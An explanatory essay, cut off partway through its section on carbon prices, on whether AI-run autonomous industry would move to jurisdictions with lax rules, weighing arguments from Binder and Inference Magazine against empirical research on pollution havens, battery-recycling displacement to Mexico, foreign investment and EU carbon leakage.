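# Would autonomous industry flee to weak-governance jurisdictions?

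## What is autonomous industry, and why might it leave places with strict rules?

Autonomous industry is production that AI systems and robots carry out with almost no human labour. It includes mines, power plants, factories and data centres, which house the computer chips that AI runs on. Safety rules for such plants could require inspections, emergency shutdown systems or a human supervisor on call. Many of these rules apply only within one country, so a firm that finds them too costly can look for a site in another. Economists have argued since the early 1990s over how often polluting factories move for this reason. A factory without workers has one less reason to stay where it is, and some writers on AI expect its owners to leave more readily.

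Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages through which production might come to run without people. In the first, AI systems direct human labour. People still do the physical work, while the AI systems watch through cameras and microphones that the workers wear and advise each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better direction, together with office workers moving into manual jobs, could raise physical output about tenfold. The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Robots take over more of the work as they improve, until they outdo the best manual workers at every task, including building more robots. The factories could then reproduce collectively without people, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single machine would need to copy itself. The third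 stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a very wide range of structures.

Strictly speaking, autonomous industry starts with the robot factories. A plant in the AI-directed stage still needs a large workforce nearby, so its owner has much the same reasons as today to build where people live.

### How far automation has gone by late 2026

No whole industry has reached the robot-factory stage. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, and five countries (China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany) installed about four fifths of that year's new ones. A few plants, known in the trade as dark factories, run with almost nobody on the floor. They predate the current AI boom. VnExpress' *No lights, no workers* traces them to the Japanese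 firm Fanuc, whose robots by 2003 were building about 50 other robots a day, unsupervised for up to a month. In China, 武 and 洪 (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, visited an ore-processing plant that its staff run from a control room two kilometres away. Xiaomi's phone factory makes a phone about every three seconds, but it is 81% automated, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, and a few people still supervise and maintain it. That seems to be the usual arrangement. *The last one turns off the lights*, from the German industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, calls it "lights-sparse", and Roland Berger's *The lights-out factory* (2026) says the fully dark plant "remains an aspiration rather than a universal reality".

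GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counted 5,684 haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026 that drove themselves or were equipped to, 3,843 of them in China. Singh's *Autonomous Mining Equipment* (2026) gives 3,832 for July 2025 and forecasts close to 5,000 by 2030, which the newer count has already passed if both use the same definition. Autonomous, autonomous-ready and remote-controlled machines together still make up only about 4.2% of key mining equipment, according to the trade magazine Mining Technology. Data centres come closest to running without people. The most automated campuses need roughly 25 to 40 operators per 100 megawatts of power, Latitude Media reports, and a $10 billion campus that Meta is building in Indiana will employ about 300 people, or one for every $33 million invested. Oracle (2026) forecasts nearly 8,000 hires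 across four US states once its AI data centres are running, but that figure includes far more than technicians. Construction still takes many workers everywhere. The largest sites need up to 4,000 builders at the peak, then a few hundred permanent staff once the crews leave (Quartz, 2026).

### The argument that industry would flee

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes the boldest version of the argument in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. AGI could also operate robots, so factories could manufacture their own workforce and industry could expand without more human workers. Binder calculates that output could then double roughly every year. He accepts that regulation would slow this growth but doubts that it could stop it, because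 firms could set up such an economy "almost anywhere" and would earn huge sums from it.

He then applies the argument to larger and larger jurisdictions. If one US state refuses the robots, the build-out moves to a neighboring state that allows them, and that state collects the windfall. If the United States as a whole refuses and China does not, China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. If both refuse, they must still keep every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI. He concludes that "someone would say yes," because the temptation never fades and any country that gave in would be far richer within a few years.

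Autonomous industry could leave places with strict rules if even one other suitable country agreed to host it. Suppose twenty countries could each host the build-out, and each had a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty would refuse is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%. Treaties and diplomatic pressure would raise that chance, while the large economic gains available to the first country to accept would lower it.

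The argument covers only outright refusal, where a firm that stays gives up the whole profit. A rule that only requires inspections takes away part of the profit, and Binder gives no reason to think that this would be enough to make a firm move. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that firms could build "almost anywhere". Binder argues that, without the need for labour, many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. This is plausible, but being able to build in a country doesn't make it the cheapest place to build.

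Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* raises a similar worry based on company law and tax. When it became easier for companies to leave Delaware, the US state where many of them are legally registered, Tesla and SpaceX re-registered in Texas and others chose Nevada. Such departures threaten Delaware's revenue, about a third of which comes from business franchise taxes. The article argues that wherever firms can easily choose their jurisdiction, governments enter a race to the bottom, loosening their rules to attract or keep business. Firms have been held back by having headquarters, managers and shareholders somewhere, and by needing to do business in the major markets. AI weakens some of these ties. As AI does more of the work, a larger share of a firm's "labour" can move between data centres, and firms made up entirely of AI systems would have even more freedom. The article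 predicts that such firms will choose locations based on the supply of computing power, the price of electricity and how favourable the regulation is.

The comparison with Delaware is limited because re-registering a firm in Texas changes which state's company law governs it without moving any machinery. An AI system that writes software or designs drugs can move almost as easily, if another data centre has room for it, but a smelter or chip plant cannot. Inference Magazine acknowledges that know-how and specialised equipment could keep even scientific research in place for some time. Its argument is therefore strongest for cognitive work, whereas Binder's is about factories and equipment. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

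### Why it might stay

The opposing view is that safety rules would have little influence on where autonomous industry goes. The simplest argument for it is that complying with rules is a small part of production costs, and that capital needs protection.

If strict rules add 2% to a factory's total costs and electricity makes up 10%, a site with no rules but electricity a quarter more expensive would save the 2% and lose 2.5%. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, similarly concludes that where researchers measure only a small effect of pollution rules on trade, the more conventional reasons for producing in one country or another must surely outweigh the rules.

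Owners want protection because they fear losing the plant. A government may seize it, a court may refuse to enforce a contract, or fighting may cut the power line. Investors who face such dangers demand a risk premium, an extra return on their money. On a campus that costs $10 billion, like Meta's in Indiana, a premium of one percentage point comes to $100 million a year. A safety rule would have to be very expensive for escaping it to be worth that much.

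### Two meanings of weak governance

People who warn of flight to "weak governance" conflate lax rules, which attract investors by lowering a firm's costs, with weak institutions, which deter them by raising costs. Rules are lax when safety, environmental or oversight requirements are light or unenforced, as in a country that lets a robot factory start up without an inspection. Weak institutions mean insecure property, unreliable courts, corruption or political instability, as in a country where an official can take over the factory after a change of government.

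Lax rules and weak institutions often occur together, because poor countries tend to have both, but they don't have to. A permissive but stable jurisdiction combines lax rules with strong institutions, and this case matters most for the argument about flight. Most of the proponents' own examples are of this kind. Binder's first destination is the neighbouring US state. Inference Magazine names Texas and Nevada, and adds Ireland, the Netherlands and some Caribbean islands as examples for tax. Investors would worry about expropriation in hardly any of these places.

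The need to protect capital is a strong reason not to move to a failing state, but hardly a reason to avoid Texas. A sceptic who doubts that industry would move to a permissive but stable jurisdiction has to rely on the claim that rules cost little compared with everything else.

### When a firm prefers one place to another

Both sides disagree about the size of a few quantities, and it helps to write the comparison down. Let A be the place with strict rules and B the place with lax ones. A firm prefers B when the compliance cost it saves exceeds B's other cost disadvantages plus the cost of moving:

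C(A) − C(B) > D + M

Here C(A) and C(B) are the compliance costs in each place, including the cost of delay. D is how much more B costs for other reasons, such as more expensive power, longer shipping routes or a higher risk premium. D is negative if B is cheaper apart from the rules, in which case the firm would go there even if the rules were the same in both places. M is the cost of moving. All four are totals over the life of the plant, in today's money.

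Delay is an underrated cost of strict rules. If a $1 billion plant would earn 10% a year, a permit that takes one year longer costs about $100 million, even if the paperwork is cheap. The claim that rules are a small part of costs is therefore more likely to hold for rules that change how a plant runs than for rules that delay its opening. A ban is the extreme case, because the compliance cost in A is then all the profit the plant would have made there. This makes Binder's refusal scenario much more persuasive than a scenario about inspections.

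Siting a new plant differs from moving an old one because of the term M. Suppose that lax rules in B would save $60 million over a plant's life and that B's disadvantages other than M come to $40 million. A firm choosing a site for a new plant has nothing to move, so M is zero and the firm builds in B. If the firm already has a plant in A with many good years left, and abandoning it and building a replacement would cost $500 million, the saving is still $60 million but the right side is now $540 million, so the firm stays. The money it spent on the old plant is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover by leaving.

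The same rule can therefore leave every existing plant in place and still cause the next one to be built abroad. Relocation thus has to mean any shift of production between places: a plant that moves, a new plant sited elsewhere, or output that a domestic producer loses to a foreign rival. A fast-growing industry is also more exposed to differences in rules than a stagnant one, because more of its plants are new. If capacity doubled every year, as in Binder's calculation, at least half of all plants would be less than a year old, and owners would have chosen their sites with M at or near zero.

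Economists call an industry footloose if it can move cheaply because transport costs, sunk plant costs and ties to nearby firms are all low. Assembling light electronics in a rented hall is footloose, but mining copper is not, even if the trucks drive themselves. Ties to nearby firms come largely from agglomeration, the gain firms get from being near suppliers, customers, skilled workers and each other. A phone maker surrounded by component makers can replace a faulty part the same afternoon. It would lose this by moving to an empty desert, so the loss belongs in D. When a firm builds or buys a plant abroad and controls it, the investment counts as foreign direct investment (FDI). Chinese carmakers' factories in Brazil are an example, and the International Federation of Robotics thinks they are the likely reason Brazil's car industry installed about three times as many robots in 2025 as the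 year before.

### Pollution havens

Most of the evidence on whether industry moves to escape strict rules comes from research on pollution. The debate intensified in the early 1990s with the North American Free Trade Agreement, which put firms in the tightly regulated United States and Canada into direct competition with firms in laxly regulated Mexico. Critics predicted an environmental disaster in Mexico and disastrous job losses in the other two countries.

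Taylor distinguishes the pollution haven effect from another claim that researchers had sometimes confused with it. The effect is that tighter environmental rules reduce a place's polluting production, or raise its imports of polluting goods, other things equal. For example, a country might tighten its limits on smoke from steel mills and import more steel as a result. Researchers often express the size of the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a one percent change in another. If a 10% rise in compliance cost goes with a 5% fall in output, the elasticity is −0.5.

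The pollution haven hypothesis is the stronger claim that freer trade moves polluting industry to countries with lax rules, as the critics expected of Mexico. Taylor describes it as a causal chain. A country's resources and technology determine its income, and richer populations want a cleaner environment, so their governments regulate more strictly. Strict rules raise production costs, especially in dirty industries, and those costs affect trade and FDI. In the basic version of the model that Taylor and Brian Copeland published in 1994, this chain leads to pollution havens, but that version leaves out every other reason for countries to trade. When those reasons are included, the effect remains but the hypothesis may fail. A strong effect is necessary for the hypothesis to hold, but not sufficient.

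The same distinction applies to autonomous industry. A country that tightens its rules on robot factories might get fewer of them than it otherwise would, even though robot factories might still cluster in strictly regulated countries with good power grids and plentiful suppliers. Predicting whether a new rule will reduce investment in a country requires knowing the size of the effect. The fear that autonomous industry will end up beyond the reach of oversight is a version of the hypothesis.

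Either claim is hard to test because cause and effect run in both directions. Trade changes a country's income and pollution, and both influence the rules its government adopts next. A simple comparison of strict and lax countries may therefore reflect industry's effect on the rules as much as the rules' effect on industry.

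## Does stricter environmental regulation move polluting production?

Stricter environmental rules push some polluting production elsewhere, but for a long time economists found little evidence of this. Adam Jaffe and three colleagues surveyed the research in 1995 and concluded that rules imposed large costs on polluting industries without appreciably changing trade. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), call this a puzzle because the reasoning behind the pollution haven effect is so simple. The usual explanation was that compliance costs are too small to matter, which is also the simplest reason to expect autonomous industry not to relocate.

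Most of the early studies were cross-sections, which compare many industries or countries at one moment. A typical one tested whether the US industries that spent the most on pollution control in a given year also faced the most imports. Some studies found the reverse, including Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger's 1993 study of the North American Free Trade Agreement, where in some results industries with higher pollution-control costs had lower imports. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) attributes such findings to the method rather than to the small size of the costs.

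### Two faults in the early comparisons

Comparing regions in a single year can hide the effect of regulation on industry. Suppose province A has copper ore and ten smelters, while province B has no ore and one smelter. The air in A is foul, so its government sets strict limits on smoke, and B's government sees no need to. If A tightens its limits and two smelters close as a result, the tighter limits have closed a fifth of A's smelters. But A still has eight times as many as B, so a single-year comparison would still suggest that strict rules favor smelting.

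One fault here is that the researcher has left out the ore, which differs between the provinces and affects how much industry they have. Economists deal with this by using panel data, which follow the same places or industries over several years, and comparing each place or industry only with its own past. This removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as geology.

The other fault is that governments change rules in response to industry. If the price of copper doubles, five new smelters may open in A, and the government may tighten its limits because of the extra smoke. Smelting and the strictness of the rules then increase together in the same province, so tracking that province over time doesn't solve the problem. An instrumental variable can help. This is something that changes the rules but has no other connection to smelting. For example, if A tightened its limits because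 its paper mills were polluting more, it would be easier to attribute a later fall in smelting to the rules.

Levinson and Taylor also point out a measurement problem. Researchers often judge how strict the rules are by what an industry spends on pollution control as a share of its value added (its sales minus what it pays for materials and other inputs). A sector might have a clean branch and a dirty branch of equal size, which spend 1% and 9%, for an average of 5%. If a new rule raises these figures to 1.2% and 12%, and imports replace three quarters of the dirty branch, the sector's average falls to about 3.4%. A researcher would then see costs fall as imports rise, even though every remaining plant faces stricter rules.

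Stricter environmental regulation may have helped shift American manufacturing towards cleaner industries. Levinson and Taylor recalculated pollution-control costs for 1974 to 1994 as if the mix of industries had stayed as it was in 1974. Their figures were higher than the recorded costs because the actual mix had become cleaner, though they could not say how much of the shift was due to regulation.

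### What better methods found

Levinson and Taylor applied both remedies to US trade with Mexico and Canada from 1977 to 1986, a period when spending on pollution control rose quickly. They had data on about 130 manufacturing sectors. For sector i in year t, they estimated

N(i,t) = a·θ(i,t) + b·T(i,t) + c(i) + d(t) + e(i,t)

N is US net imports (imports minus exports) as a share of the sector's US shipments, θ is the sector's pollution-control spending as a share of value added, and T is the tariff. c(i) accounts for permanent differences between sectors, d(t) accounts for anything that affects all sectors in the same year, and e is the remaining error. The coefficient a measures the pollution haven effect.

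Their instruments relied on the fact that US states set much of environmental policy and that industries cluster in different states. A sector may face a change in rules simply because other sectors in the same states pollute more, or because incomes there are rising and people want cleaner air. For each sector, they therefore averaged income per person and other sectors' emissions of 14 pollutants across the states, giving more weight to states where the sector produced more in 1977. They left out the states that border the trading partner, since trade itself could have drawn factories there.

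The table gives their estimates of a under four methods. Each figure is the rise in net imports, in percentage points of shipments, associated with a one-percentage-point rise in pollution-control costs.

| Method | Trade with Mexico | Trade with Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Compare sectors with each other, using averages over the period | −0.02 (indistinguishable from zero) | 1.40 |
| Compare each sector's change between 1977 and 1986 | 0.08 (weak evidence) | 1.23 |
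| Follow each sector year by year | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Follow each sector year by year, with instruments | 0.14 | 0.79 |

A researcher who used only the simplest method would have found no pollution haven effect for Mexico. Mexico's advantage was probably in low-pollution, labour-intensive goods, so the United States bought more from it in sectors where American firms spent almost nothing on pollution control. Canada probably had an advantage in resource industries, many of them dirty, and the simplest method exaggerated the effect for Canada. Leaving out such differences can therefore bias a result in either direction.

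Using instrumental variables, Levinson and Taylor estimate that a 1% rise in pollution-control costs raised net imports by about 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada. They estimate that rising costs increased the average sector's net imports by $14 million from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, or about 10% of the growth in trade with these countries. In the 20 sectors where costs rose most, they rose about four times as much as in the average sector. If the same coefficients hold for those sectors, rising costs increased their net imports by $82 million from Mexico and $453 million from Canada, well over half of the growth in their trade. Levinson and Taylor warn that a coefficient estimated at the average may not hold at the extremes.

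The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The instruments fail the Sargan test, a standard check of whether a set of instruments is valid, so at least one of them may affect trade other than through the rules. When Levinson and Taylor tried other sets of instruments, their estimates ranged from 0.08 to 0.30 for Mexico and from 0.57 to 1.73 for Canada, always above the figures without instruments. Their cost data also cover only the running costs of pollution control, leaving out new equipment and the cost of delay.

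### Mobile industries respond most

Ederington and colleagues suspected that averaging over all industries and trading partners hid larger effects. They used data on 382 US manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992 and compared each industry with its own past. The average elasticity of net imports with respect to pollution-control costs was about 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At that elasticity, a 20% rise in these costs went with a rise of less than 1% in an industry's net imports.

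When they split trade by partner, they found no significant effect for trade with members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. For trade with all other countries, the elasticity was about 0.2, five times the overall figure. Most trade is among rich countries with similar rules, and a firm that moves between them escapes little regulation. The result is somewhat fragile, however. When they instead grouped countries by an index of how strict their environmental rules were, the coefficient for the lax group was less than half the non-OECD one and not statistically significant.

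They then looked at three things that could hold an industry in place: the cost of shipping its products, the value of its buildings relative to its sales, and how closely its US plants clustered together, a rough sign of agglomeration. Cement and flat glass had some of the highest plant costs, while book publishing and bicycle making had some of the lowest. For industries in the most mobile fifth on all three measures the elasticity was 0.32, against 0.04 for those in the least mobile fifth. Suppose that pollution-control costs rise by one percentage point of material costs in an industry with $10 billion of shipments. Net imports would rise by about $150 million if the industry were highly mobile and by about $20 million if it were among the least mobile. (The article's text describes these changes as decreases in net imports, but its coefficients imply increases.)

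When Ederington and colleagues tested the three measures together, only plant cost remained statistically significant, and it explained most of the variation between industries. Ties to nearby firms may still matter, because the study's index is a poor measure of agglomeration. An industry may cluster in one part of the United States because of a local resource and still be able to move abroad.

Sunk plant costs may deter even a firm choosing its first site from building in a lax country, because the plant could outlast the lax rules. Ederington and colleagues suggest that firms with high plant costs will be reluctant to move if they expect the difference in rules to be temporary, while firms with low plant costs can pursue even a short-lived advantage. If so, sunk costs could slow autonomous industry's move to lax countries even while most of its plants are new.

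Their last test addresses the claim that compliance costs are too small to matter. Pollution control averaged about 1% of material costs. If low costs explained why researchers had struggled to find an effect, the effect should be stronger in industries with much higher costs, such as chemicals and metals. If anything, it was weaker. The difference disappeared once they accounted for how easily each industry could relocate, which suggests that heavily polluting industries respond less because they are harder to move.

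This result counts against the idea that firms ignore rules until the cost passes some threshold. But the estimates are for each percentage point of cost, so a rule that adds only a tenth of a point should still have very little effect. Ederington and colleagues argue that the same intuition applies to any regulatory change, and they suggest studying health and safety standards in later research.

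Dirty industries take part in world trade even though they are hard to move. Copeland, Shapiro and Taylor (2021), in *Globalization and the Environment*, calculate that about 22% of the output of the world's five dirtiest industries crossed a border in 2009, compared with 5% for the five cleanest. However, the clean industries are services such as real estate and finance, and the dirtiest industry, electricity, gas and water supply, traded only 2% of its output. The comparison is therefore compatible with the findings of Ederington and colleagues, who looked only at manufacturing.

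Karlsson (2025), in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?*, studied trade among 31 countries between 1990 and 2006 with a gravity model. The basic model predicts more trade between larger economies and less between distant ones, and this version also accounts for how easily each country can trade with all the others. Karlsson found no effect of environmental rules on exports across manufacturing as a whole. In the five most polluting sectors, however, a country that became 10% stricter relative to its trading partner exported about 1.1% less to it. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the data included goods that countries sold at home, and became significant again only when the model also accounted for the general growth of international trade.

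The results for single sectors are more informative. Karlsson found a robust effect in three of nine polluting sectors: iron and steel, industrial chemicals, and other chemicals. In these sectors, a 10% rise in relative strictness cut exports by about 1.4%. Earlier researchers had classed all three as footloose, meaning that they depend little on local resources, but a steelworks is still an enormous sunk investment. The findings therefore support a role for mobility in general, but do not confirm that plant cost is the main thing keeping industries in place.

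### Plants that move within one country

Studies of plant siting look at where firms build, instead of using trade figures to see where goods come from. Some of the most influential compare places within the United States. Under the Clean Air Act, an area (usually a county) that breaches a federal air-quality standard is given "non-attainment" status, and its factories can then face much stricter regulation. Neighbouring counties can therefore have very different rules while sharing the same federal courts, currency and highways.

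*North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) cites Becker and Henderson (2000) and Greenstone (2002) as influential evidence that rules displaced industry from one US region to another. Levinson and Taylor describe the effects in this group of panel studies as small but statistically significant. These studies are the closest parallel to Binder's scenario of neighbouring US states, because a firm that moves a few counties away keeps all of its legal protection.

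Comparisons between regions can overstate how much production a country loses. If a plant moves from a strict county to a lax one, the difference between their plant counts changes by two, although the country still has the same number of plants. Evidence that production leaves the country is harder to find. Rema Hanna found in 2010 that the Clean Air Act amendments led American firms to invest more abroad, but, as Tanaka and colleagues point out, the increase did not go disproportionately to developing countries.

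Pollution can also shift between places without any plant moving. *Administrative Boundary Reforms and Firm Pollution in China* (2026) examines reforms that changed the administrative status of Chinese counties. Nitrogen oxide emissions rose in neighbouring counties because firms already there polluted more while producing as much as before. The study found no significant arrival of new polluting firms, but a researcher who measured only pollution could have mistaken the increase for relocation. Researchers can also easily mistake existing firms for new ones. Of the firms that appeared to enter in 1998, the first year of the study's data, 92.4% already existed.

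### How battery recycling moved to Mexico

The clearest case of displacement from a rich country to a poorer one is the recycling of lead-acid batteries, the kind that most cars use. Recycling plants recover the lead to sell to makers of new batteries, and they give off lead dust in the process. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Tanaka and colleagues used this sudden gap to study the effects in both countries.

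The new limit reduced airborne lead in the United States. Near plants where the air had exceeded the limit, lead concentrations fell by 44% compared with areas around other lead-emitting plants. Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. A statistical test placed the break in the trend between May and August 2009.

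Recycling in Mexico grew to match. From 2003 to 2008, the value added of its battery recyclers rose by 62%, somewhat less than the average for similar metal industries. Over the next five years it rose by 243%, while the average for the other industries fell by 2%. Babies born near the Mexican plants were also more likely to be underweight. Tanaka and colleagues compared mothers living within two miles of a plant with those living two to four miles away. In hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by 4.8 percentage points from 12.8%. They found no significant change in private or other public hospitals.

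Most of the American industry stayed where it was. US output of lead from recycled batteries fell by 13% between 2007 and 2014, and five of the 15 plants operating in 2007 had closed by the end of 2014. Johnson Controls, a large maker of car parts, built a new recycling plant in South Carolina, which it announced in June 2009, five months after the new limit took effect. Some owners evidently preferred to invest in cleaner equipment. In Mexico, the number of recycling plants that the researchers could identify in the census rose only from 11 to 15 between 2008 and 2013, so much of the growth may have come from existing plants. Spare capacity at existing plants would let production shift long before anyone finished building a new factory.

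The apparent cost of compliance was surprisingly low. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate of $9.6 million a year for 14 plants together. American recyclers produced about a million metric tons of lead a year, so the cost was roughly $10 a ton, a tiny fraction of the price of lead. It seems more likely that older plants faced much higher costs than the average, or that owners also feared the tougher regulation that comes with non-attainment status, but a very small difference in cost may have been enough to move part of the industry. Either way, the average cost of a rule can be a poor guide to how many firms will leave.

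The case is persuasive because the rule changed on a known date, by a large amount, and on only one side of the border. The destination was also easy to predict, since the United States had hazardous waste export agreements only with Canada and Mexico. But battery recycling may not be typical. Tanaka and colleagues note that it has high pollution-control costs and that its inputs and outputs are fairly easy to transport, a combination Ederington and colleagues found uncommon.

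Writing for VoxEU, an economics website, the three researchers present the case as a counterexample to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2020*, which accepts that polluters could have fled to developing countries but says "this has not happened". They expect further research to show that such effects are more widespread. They also note that Mexico tightened its own rules on battery recycling in 2015. A firm that had built a plant there to escape American rules would have operated under the old Mexican rules for about six years, which is short compared with a smelter's working life.

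### Building abroad and buying abroad

Relocation can also show up in foreign direct investment, though this includes both building new plants abroad and buying existing ones. In *Environmental regulation and FDI*, Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026) separated the two using data on 79,696 manufacturing projects between 2003 and 2018, from 75 origin countries to 105 destinations. They measured each country's strictness using a survey in which business executives rated its environmental rules and their enforcement.

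Across all projects, the study found no significant effect from environmental rules at home or in the destination. But acquisitions did respond to rules at home, and a 10% rise in strictness was associated with about 3% more acquisitions abroad. The effect was much larger when polluting industries in rich countries invested in poorer ones. For these investments, a 10% rise in strictness at home was associated with 15.9% more acquisitions and 7.5% more new plants, although the evidence for new plants is weak. For the United States, these increases would mean nearly six extra acquisitions and about five extra new plants.

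Carril-Caccia and colleagues suggest two reasons why acquisitions respond more. Buying a plant usually involves lower sunk costs than building one, and governments often exempt existing plants from new rules, so the buyer may inherit lighter requirements. But a purchase relocates production only if the new owner then makes more there and less at home, and the study did not measure output. New plants are better evidence of relocation and more relevant to a fast-growing industry.

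Strict rules at home pushed polluting firms from rich countries towards poorer countries, where rules are mostly lighter, but among those countries, laxer rules did not significantly attract them. When their home country became stricter, firms in cleaner industries built fewer new plants abroad, and they tended to favour strict destinations for the plants they did build. Carril-Caccia and colleagues mention a good environmental reputation and the prospect of stable policy as possible reasons. If makers of robots and electronics think similarly, some of them might prefer a strict country. In a 2015 study of Dutch investment, Steven Poelhekke and Frederick van der Ploeg found signs of flight to lax countries in traditional capital-intensive industries, but the opposite in machinery, electrical goods and cars.

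Other researchers have found that the destination's rules do affect investment. According to Carril-Caccia and colleagues, Chiappini and Gerard (2025) used a new measure of strictness and found that countries with stricter rules received less foreign investment, especially if they were emerging economies. This is probably because firms go to poorer countries to save money and to richer ones to reach customers, so extra costs deter them more in poorer countries. Bialek and Weichenrieder (2021) found that strict rules in the destination deterred German firms from building new plants in polluting industries but had less influence on acquisitions. Their finding on new plants contradicts the 2026 results.

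The disagreement is hard to settle because the 2026 study cannot rule out that investment influenced the rules. Carril-Caccia and colleagues checked for this using instruments and found no sign of it, but the test was too imprecise to be reassuring. One instrumented estimate of the effect of home rules on total investment was an elasticity of 0.4 with a margin of error of about 3, which is compatible with a very large effect, no effect, or an effect in the opposite direction.

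### Why the estimates still differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure strictness. Some use spending on pollution control, which falls when the dirtiest plants leave. Others use executives' ratings, which are opinions that a country's general reputation may influence. Karlsson used an OECD index of 15 kinds of environmental policy, which covers only part of what a particular plant has to do. Tanaka and colleagues did not need such a measure because they could compare two legal limits on one pollutant before and after a known date.

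The measured effect also depends on how broadly a study defines an industry. A study of broad sectors would usually count battery recycling under primary metals, together with steel mills and copper smelters that had no reason to move in 2009, so the quadrupling of battery exports would barely show. Such a study can correctly find a small average effect and still miss an industry that is moving quickly. For the same reason, an average for all manufacturing would be a poor forecast for one kind of robot factory.

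The period studied may also affect the results. Karlsson notes that most studies in the early, sceptical reviews used data from before 1990, whereas the newer ones that find effects cover the 1990s and 2000s. In the 31 countries of that study, international trade grew almost 100% faster than domestic trade between 1990 and 2006. Perhaps pollution havens were rare until trade became cheap enough. That would help explain why the results became more consistent, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Levinson and Taylor found an effect in data from 1977 to 1986.

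Some of the confusion also comes from researchers answering different questions. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded in a 2014 review that environmental rules had a negligible effect on trade and investment compared with other factors. They were asking what determines where industry is, which is mostly markets, labour, raw materials and nearby firms. The panel studies estimate what happens when one country tightens a rule and everything else stays the same. A rule can affect where a firm builds its next plant even if it explains almost nothing about where industry is now.

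The strongest results come from cases where a rule changed sharply in one place, researchers followed a narrowly defined industry over time, and the industry's products were cheap to ship to somewhere with lighter rules. Weak results mostly come from studies that average over industries that could not easily move and trading partners with similar rules. Even the strong results concern modest costs. In Levinson and Taylor's data, pollution control cost 1.2% of value added in the average sector and less than 12% in the most burdened one. A ban on autonomous factories, or a permit that took five years, would cost a firm far more, so these estimates can't reliably predict how the firm would respond.

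## Do carbon prices push factories abroad?

Carbon prices have diverted some new investment from the places that charge them, but most existing factories have stayed and kept producing. A carbon price makes firms pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, through a tax or through permits. When only some countries charge one, emissions may rise elsewhere as a result, which economists call carbon leakage. Carbon prices provide a better test of whether regulation drives industry abroad than most environmental rules do, because researchers know what a tonne costs and don't have to infer strictness from firms' spending or executives' opinions. However, governments have usually compensated the firms they were most afraid of losing, which complicates the test.

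### How free permits weaken the reason to leave

Most of the evidence comes from the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which started in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. The EU caps their total emissions and issues permits up to the cap. At the end of each year, a plant's owner must hand in one permit for every tonne the plant has emitted. Owners who run short buy permits from owners who have extra, and this trade sets the price.

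Cement and steel makers received free permits for about four fifths of their emissions, according to *Environmental Policy and Investment Location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2022). Suppose a cement works emits 500,000 tonnes a year and a permit for one tonne costs €20. Without free permits, its owner pays €10 million a year and could save all of it by producing in a country with no carbon price. If the government gives the owner 400,000 permits, the owner buys only 100,000, and moving would save €2 million a year. In the inequality C(A) − C(B) > D + M, free permits lower C(A), the compliance cost in the strict place.

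This works only if the owner loses the free permits by closing the plant. An owner who kept them after moving could sell them for €8 million a year, so moving would still bring the full €10 million gain.

The owner still has a reason to pollute less, because cutting emissions by 10,000 tonnes means buying 10,000 fewer permits, which saves €200,000. In theory, free permits therefore keep factories from moving abroad without weakening the incentive to cut emissions. But cement and steel makers have barely reduced their emissions since 2005, while the power sector has halved its own.

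Permits were also cheap for most of the years that researchers have studied. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, report that the price fell from a peak of over €30 to almost nothing at the end of 2007, after it emerged that the cap was too loose to matter. It returned to €30 in 2008, then fell to between €8 and €15 through 2012. Studies that find no leakage in these years may therefore show only that firms don't leave when the price is low and compensation is generous.

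### Most regulated factories stayed

Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, looked for leakage among multinationals. It should be easiest to find there, because a company that already has plants on several continents can shift output without building anything. In the survey they used, 1,122 such companies reported their emissions by region between 2007 and 2014, and 261 of them owned plants in the EU ETS. If the carbon price had pushed production out, Europe's share of the 261 firms' emissions should have fallen relative to its share of the other firms' emissions. It did not, even in the sectors that the European Commission considered most at risk. The regulated firms' European emissions fell by about 9% relative to the others, with no matching rise elsewhere.

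These estimates don't rule out a little leakage. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculate that it could account for at most 14% of the regulated firms' European emissions cuts between 2008 and 2014. They also tracked emissions only within each company, so they would have missed the emissions of a foreign rival that took a European firm's customers.

Colmer and colleagues used government records on French manufacturers to check for lost customers. They compared regulated firms with similar unregulated ones and found that the EU ETS cut the regulated firms' emissions by 14% in its first phase (2005 to 2007) and 16% in its second (2008 to 2012). Value added and employment did not detectably fall at the regulated firms, though they should have if rivals had been taking their business. The firms also did not import more of their inputs, or more carbon-intensive ones.

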